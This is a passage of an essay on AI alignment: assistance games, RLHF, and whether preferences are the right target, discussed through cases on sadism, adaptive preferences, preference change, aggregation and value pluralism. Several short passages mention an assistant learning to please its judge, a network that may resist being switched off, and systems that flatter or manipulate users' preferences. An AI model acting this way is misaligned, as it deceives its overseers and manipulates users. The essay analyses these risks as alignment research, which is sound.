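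None of these papers reports a deployed language model trained as an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues propose such training as future work, and in 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe RLHF as the conventional method. In Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, each message is an action and a written task description is the hidden θ. One language model would play a user with that task in mind, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the code must pass.

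An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask what the user meant, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. In RLHF as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, raters compare single replies, and a question may lose to a confident guess. They also argue that the assistant would gain less by deceiving the user, since the judge knows the real task. This argument depends on the judge being hard to fool. In the theory the reward is what the person truly wants, but training would have to use a language model's verdict instead, and a capable assistant might learn to please the judge.

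The robot in the off-switch game defers because its designers gave it explicit probabilities and a rule for using them. Training a neural network on an assistance game instead rewards it for behaving like that robot in the training conversations. A network that tracks what the user might want would earn that reward, but so would one that had only learned when people like to be asked a question, and the two could behave very differently when somebody tries to switch them off.

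## Are the preferences shown in human behaviour the right target?

An assistance game assumes that the person's reward function is worth maximising. Even if a machine could infer exactly what everyone prefers, more data about behaviour would not show whether it should satisfy those preferences.

### The case for satisfying preferences

There are good reasons to target the preferences people show in their behaviour, as Russell does in his first principle. A person's preferences include what she wants for her children and her country, so satisfying them is not the same as indulging her. She usually knows more about her own life than any designer does. And if the machine had a different target, someone would have to choose it, probably the company selling the machine.

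Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this way of thinking "preferentist" and argue against most of it. The preferentist case depends on assuming that people's preferences are worth satisfying, that they stay the same long enough for a machine to serve them, that a machine can add them up across people, and that each person's preferences fit on a single scale.

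### Cruelty and envy

Some people want others to suffer. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, argues that for some people this is a genuine preference, at least under some conditions. If so, a machine can't treat all cruelty as a mistake that clearer thinking would correct.

Adding up people's preferences doesn't always protect a victim of cruelty. Suppose humiliating Bob lowers his wellbeing by 10 units and raises each spectator's by 3. With three spectators the total change is -1, but with four it is +2, and a machine that maximised the total would humiliate him. In one line of his slides on provably beneficial AI, Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. If Alice's utility is a + c·b, where a is her own wellbeing and b is Bob's, the machine would replace any negative c with zero, and would therefore ignore the spectators' enjoyment of Bob's humiliation.

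A negative c, meaning a negative weight on another person's wellbeing, can have respectable causes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split €10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse very low offers. A woman who refuses €2 gives up that money to stop the other player from getting €8. If we count euros as wellbeing, accepting is worth 2 + 8c to her and refusing is worth 0, so her c must be below −0.25. A machine that set c to zero would accept any offer on her behalf, and people who dealt with it would soon learn to offer her a cent.

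She would probably say that she was being fair, and some evidence can support her. In experiments, people accept low offers more readily when a random device has set the split, which suggests that they object to being treated unfairly and not just to having less. A machine could therefore sometimes tell envy from fairness by varying the circumstances. But somebody must still make the moral judgment that fairness counts and envy doesn't, and Russell was hoping to keep such judgments out of the machine.

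### Learning to expect less

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The economist Amartya Sen, who made the survey well known, thought they reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

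The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development*. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men earned more and could move up to better jobs closed to women, and she accepted this as the way things were. A machine observing her would have seen her arrive for work every morning and could have mistaken her acceptance for a preference.

Part of this problem is ordinary in inference. If nobody would have given Jayamma a better job, her turning up shows only that she preferred this work to no work. Adaptation makes the problem harder, because someone in her position may sincerely say that she doesn't want a better job.

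A defender of preferences can reply that the machine should serve the preferences people would have if they knew about the alternatives and had a real chance at them. Sometimes there is evidence of what those preferences are. Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who did not complain about malnutrition or dirty water until a government programme brought them together. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. A machine would have needed to predict these demands before the programme started. But a machine too ready to make such predictions would also wrongly conclude that a contented monk wants a bigger house.

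A social order can mislead a machine in the same way as a room can. RLSP, the algorithm that learned from the state of Alice's room, assumes that people who live with an arrangement have shaped it to suit themselves. Suppose that thirty women at a kiln would each gain 10 units from equal pay and promotion, and that the owner would lose 20. A version of RLSP that treated the kiln as one household, with everyone counting equally, would infer from decades of unequal treatment that the women would gain at most 20 units in total from equality, or two-thirds of a unit each. Their true total gain is 300. The other explanation is that the owner's wishes have counted at least fifteen times as much as each woman's. The arrangement fits both explanations, and the women may have left little written evidence to help decide between them.

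### Which Bob?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, ask whether a machine should serve a person's past, present or future self. In their example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that spends years with Alice can also influence what she will want, which makes the question harder.

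In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the start he doesn't want to see them, and each one is worth −100 to him. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the total for showing him three in a row.

| Whose judgment counts | Total for three conspiracy theories |
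|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A machine that serves whatever preferences Bob has at each moment will convert him, because his later enjoyment outweighs his initial dislike. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period work roughly like this. They think ordinary RLHF is closer to serving the preferences Bob has at the end, because raters judge an answer only after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

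Serving the preferences Bob had at the start is safer in this case. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first encounters the machine, it will keep him one, and it will try to pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to carry on, even though he comes to hate it.

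Making the machine plan over fewer steps helps in some cases. A machine that plans over only two steps gains nothing by converting Bob, since −100 and +100 cancel out. But clickbait brings a reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so in that case a machine that plans over fewer steps does more harm than one that plans further ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows the machine to act only if every self Bob could become would be at least as happy with the result as with the machine doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. The same rule would prevent a lot of teaching and therapy, which people often value because it changes them.

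They also point out that a different story can reverse our intuitions while the numbers stay the same. Suppose the machine offers Bob piano practice, which he hates as a beginner (−100) and loves once he can play (+100). Many parents would tell him to keep going. So a rule based only on the rewards can't both protect Bob from conspiracy theories and get him through his first piano lessons. It needs some account of which kinds of influence are legitimate.

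The best reply is that people help friends whose wishes change, and usually do it acceptably, without a theory of how to do it. This makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic that machines could too. A machine could also ask Bob in advance which influences he would welcome. His answer might change later, but he could at least rule out some of the worst influences before they changed him.

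### Adding people up

In his reply to Gardels, Russell says that disagreement between people is "far from impossible to handle". He argues that a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities doesn't impose one culture's values on another, because an action that affects only Chinese people will reflect only what they want. Where people's wishes conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs whether or not a machine is involved.

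The usual argument for a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which include being able to rank every pair of options. It also assumes that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the machine does too. The machine's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

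U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose a robot can mend either Alice's bicycle or Bob's radio, but not both. Alice and Bob each give 1 to their own repair and 0 to the other's, so with equal weights the options tie. If we multiply Bob's numbers by ten, the radio wins by 10 to 1, and his behaviour can't show which set of numbers is right.

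One way to compare preferences across people is to give everyone a scale from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best. This treats Bob's best life as exactly as good for him as Alice's is for her, which is a decision about equality rather than a measurement. Harsanyi suggested imagining an equal chance of being any of the people affected. This leads to equal weights, but whoever imagines it still has to judge whether it is better to be Alice with a bicycle or Bob with a radio. People can make such judgments in clear cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example that one person's severe illness should obviously count for more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. They think closer cases need a moral argument that utility theory doesn't supply.

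Harsanyi's theorem also requires people to agree about how likely things are. Russell and two colleagues showed in 2018 that when people disagree, the weights on their preferences should shift towards those whose predictions come true. Suppose Alice and Bob share a farm robot and start with equal weights. Alice thinks the chance of drought is 80%, and Bob thinks it is 20%. If there is a drought, Alice's weight rises to 0.8 and Bob's falls to 0.2. Both would accept this beforehand, since each expects to be right. But over time, people with less access to good information would lose their influence.

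Adding up people's preferences, even with fair weights, can have consequences that few people would accept. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more out of everything than other people that a machine maximizing the sum should give it all the resources. In what Russell calls the Somalia problem, a household robot that cares equally about everyone leaves its owner's dinner uncooked and goes to help people in greater need. That may be the right thing to do, but nobody would buy the robot.

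Developers who pool ratings from many people mostly avoid these questions, but they still settle them by their choice of method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that standard RLHF amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats B by 60 votes to 40. But A's Borda score is 120 and B's is 140, so if every pair comes up equally often, the reward model will favour B. Without C, it would have favoured A, and neither result depends on how strongly the raters held their preferences.

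### When values have no common scale

The theorem assumes that each person can rank every pair of options, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. One sign of this is that an extra €100 for moving would not decide the matter, as it would if she found the two exactly equal.

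A machine that assumes she has a utility function will misunderstand her. If she is as likely to stay as to move, both with and without the €100, a machine using the Boltzmann rule will infer that the money is worth nothing to her, and it might stop trying to save her money.

Making the machine uncertain about her utility function doesn't solve this, because every possibility it considers is a utility function. Spizzirri (2026) raises this objection to assistance games in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that the assumption that values take this form looks like a modelling choice but is already a normative commitment. Spizzirri concludes that the assumption is false, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. That conclusion is too strong, because many philosophers reject Berlin's view, and a defender of utility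 functions could say that the woman has a preference but hasn't worked out what it is.

Designers can also give the machine a separate reward for each value and have it rule out only options that another option beats or equals on every value. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose from what is left. It can weight the values, which brings back the common scale, or choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which would take too long. But the woman has the same problem, and if she eventually moves, nobody will think she has failed to act on her values. When a decision is hers, the machine can explain the options and leave the choice to her. The objection is stronger when a system decides for many people at once, as in Spizzirri's example of content moderation, where free expression and users' safety repeatedly conflict.

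Some economists and philosophers argue that gaps in preferences are irrational because other people can exploit them. Suppose the woman has a ticket to move and €100. She has no preference between that and staying, or between staying and the ticket alone, so she might swap the ticket and €100 for staying, then swap staying for the ticket alone. She would end up €100 poorer for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple defence, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap. A machine could follow the same rule, so it doesn't have to fill the gaps in her preferences to protect her.

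### Learning several values at once

Some researchers accept that people have several distinct values and try to learn how much weight each person gives to them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a survey in which 388 Swiss travellers each made nine choices between two train routes that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. Their program learned to score each route on each value, sorted the travellers into groups, and gave each group its own weights.

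| Group | Average size | Main value (weight) | Choices the group's weights matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | Comfort (0.92) | 86.5% |
| 2 | 88 | Saving time (0.70) | 79.7% |
| 3 | 38 | Saving money (0.89) | 81.6% |

The groups partly corresponded to people's reasons for travelling, which the program had not seen. Business travellers made up 23% of the second group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the third group as overall. But each traveller was asked about only one kind of trip, so the groups may reflect differences between trips more than differences between people. For example, the same person may pay for speed on the way to a meeting and look for the cheapest ticket on Saturday.

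The size of the comfort group is also suspicious. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of comparisons where neither route had both advantages, the program could rank either one as more comfortable. When it had to use one set of weights for everybody, it put nearly all the weight on comfort, possibly because this freedom helped it fit the choices. Its measure of comfort may therefore partly capture whatever the other two values couldn't explain.

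With three groups, the weights matched 84.5% of choices on average, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. An ordinary reward model that didn't use the named values matched about 96%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's choices are too complex for a simple weighting of easily understood values. But a traveller can read the weights and object to them, which isn't possible with the better-fitting model.

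These were stated choices in a survey. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) covers learning from behaviour. It used simulated firefighters, who weighed professional practice against saving people at any cost, and simulated drivers on a map of part of Shanghai, who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program first learned what each value meant from comparisons between trajectories, then used maximum-entropy IRL to find how much weight each agent gave each value.

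The program recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. With the drivers, it reproduced every route but sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. On this map, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. On a map where the fastest road used the most fuel, they could lead to different routes, and a machine acting for this driver might take a slower road for the sake of sustainability, which the driver didn't care about.

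The conditions were also very favourable, because the agents were programs designed to follow a weighted sum and the learning program had their complete policies instead of a sample of trips. Both studies assume that the weights exist, so they can't show that Berlin was wrong, but they demonstrate that a machine can keep values separate while it learns. This would let it detect when two values conflict and ask.

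### Other things a machine could aim at

The alternative closest to Russell's view is to aim at reflective preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a decision someone thought about for a month counts for more than one made in a hurry. This would require evidence of what people wanted before and after they learned something, and whether any change lasted. Researchers could give a hundred people a week of information and discussion about saving for retirement, have a machine predict their final views, and ask them again a year later.

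They could also change the order of the speakers. If groups that began with similar views reached very different conclusions depending on who spoke first, there would be no single reflective preference for the machine to find. And if Buhler is right about sadism, some people might want others to suffer even after thinking about it carefully.

Wellbeing is a better target for the Bengali widows, because a doctor could have found that they were ill whatever they said. Sen and Nussbaum argue for looking at what people are actually able to do, such as eat properly, read, or go out without fear. A machine with this aim would need medical records, measures of nutrition and literacy, and repeated reports of how people feel, and would rely much less on people's choices.

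These measures can conflict with each other as well as with people's choices. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. About two-thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain, apparently because they remembered its milder ending. A machine that minimised pain from moment to moment would overrule their choice, while one that aimed to give them the better memory would hurt them for longer. Targeting wellbeing also gives less weight to the choice of a mountaineer who knows the risks and goes anyway.

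Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align a system with norms than with preferences. The norms should suit the system's social role and be agreed on by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it recognises when a choice is hard and leaves it to that person. It also supports the person's values even when a passing request conflicts with them, and refuses to harm others on the person's behalf. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like it themselves.

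Agreed norms can also protect a minority that would lose out if everyone's preferences were added up. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, the total would favour it, but a norm could give copyright holders a veto. Norms don't replace value learning, though, because an assistant that follows them must still find out whether its user wants soup or fish. Both this assistant and Russell's machine would be cautious about assuming what people want.

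The main worry is that people may never agree on which standards an AI system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people don't need to agree on everything. Each group can use its own standards for a system that hardly affects anyone else, and people who can't agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree on minimum safety standards. The system could also follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated, but then it has to predict the result of a negotiation that never happened, which may be as hard as predicting what someone would want on reflection.

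To aim at agreed norms, a machine would need evidence of what the norms are and how people agreed to them, including who took part, what they knew, and whether they could refuse. Evidence that everyone follows a norm wouldn't show that they had agreed to it. At Jayamma's kiln, a machine could have learned the pay rates and promotion rules in a morning, but to find out whether the women had agreed to them, it would have needed to know what happened to anyone who complained.
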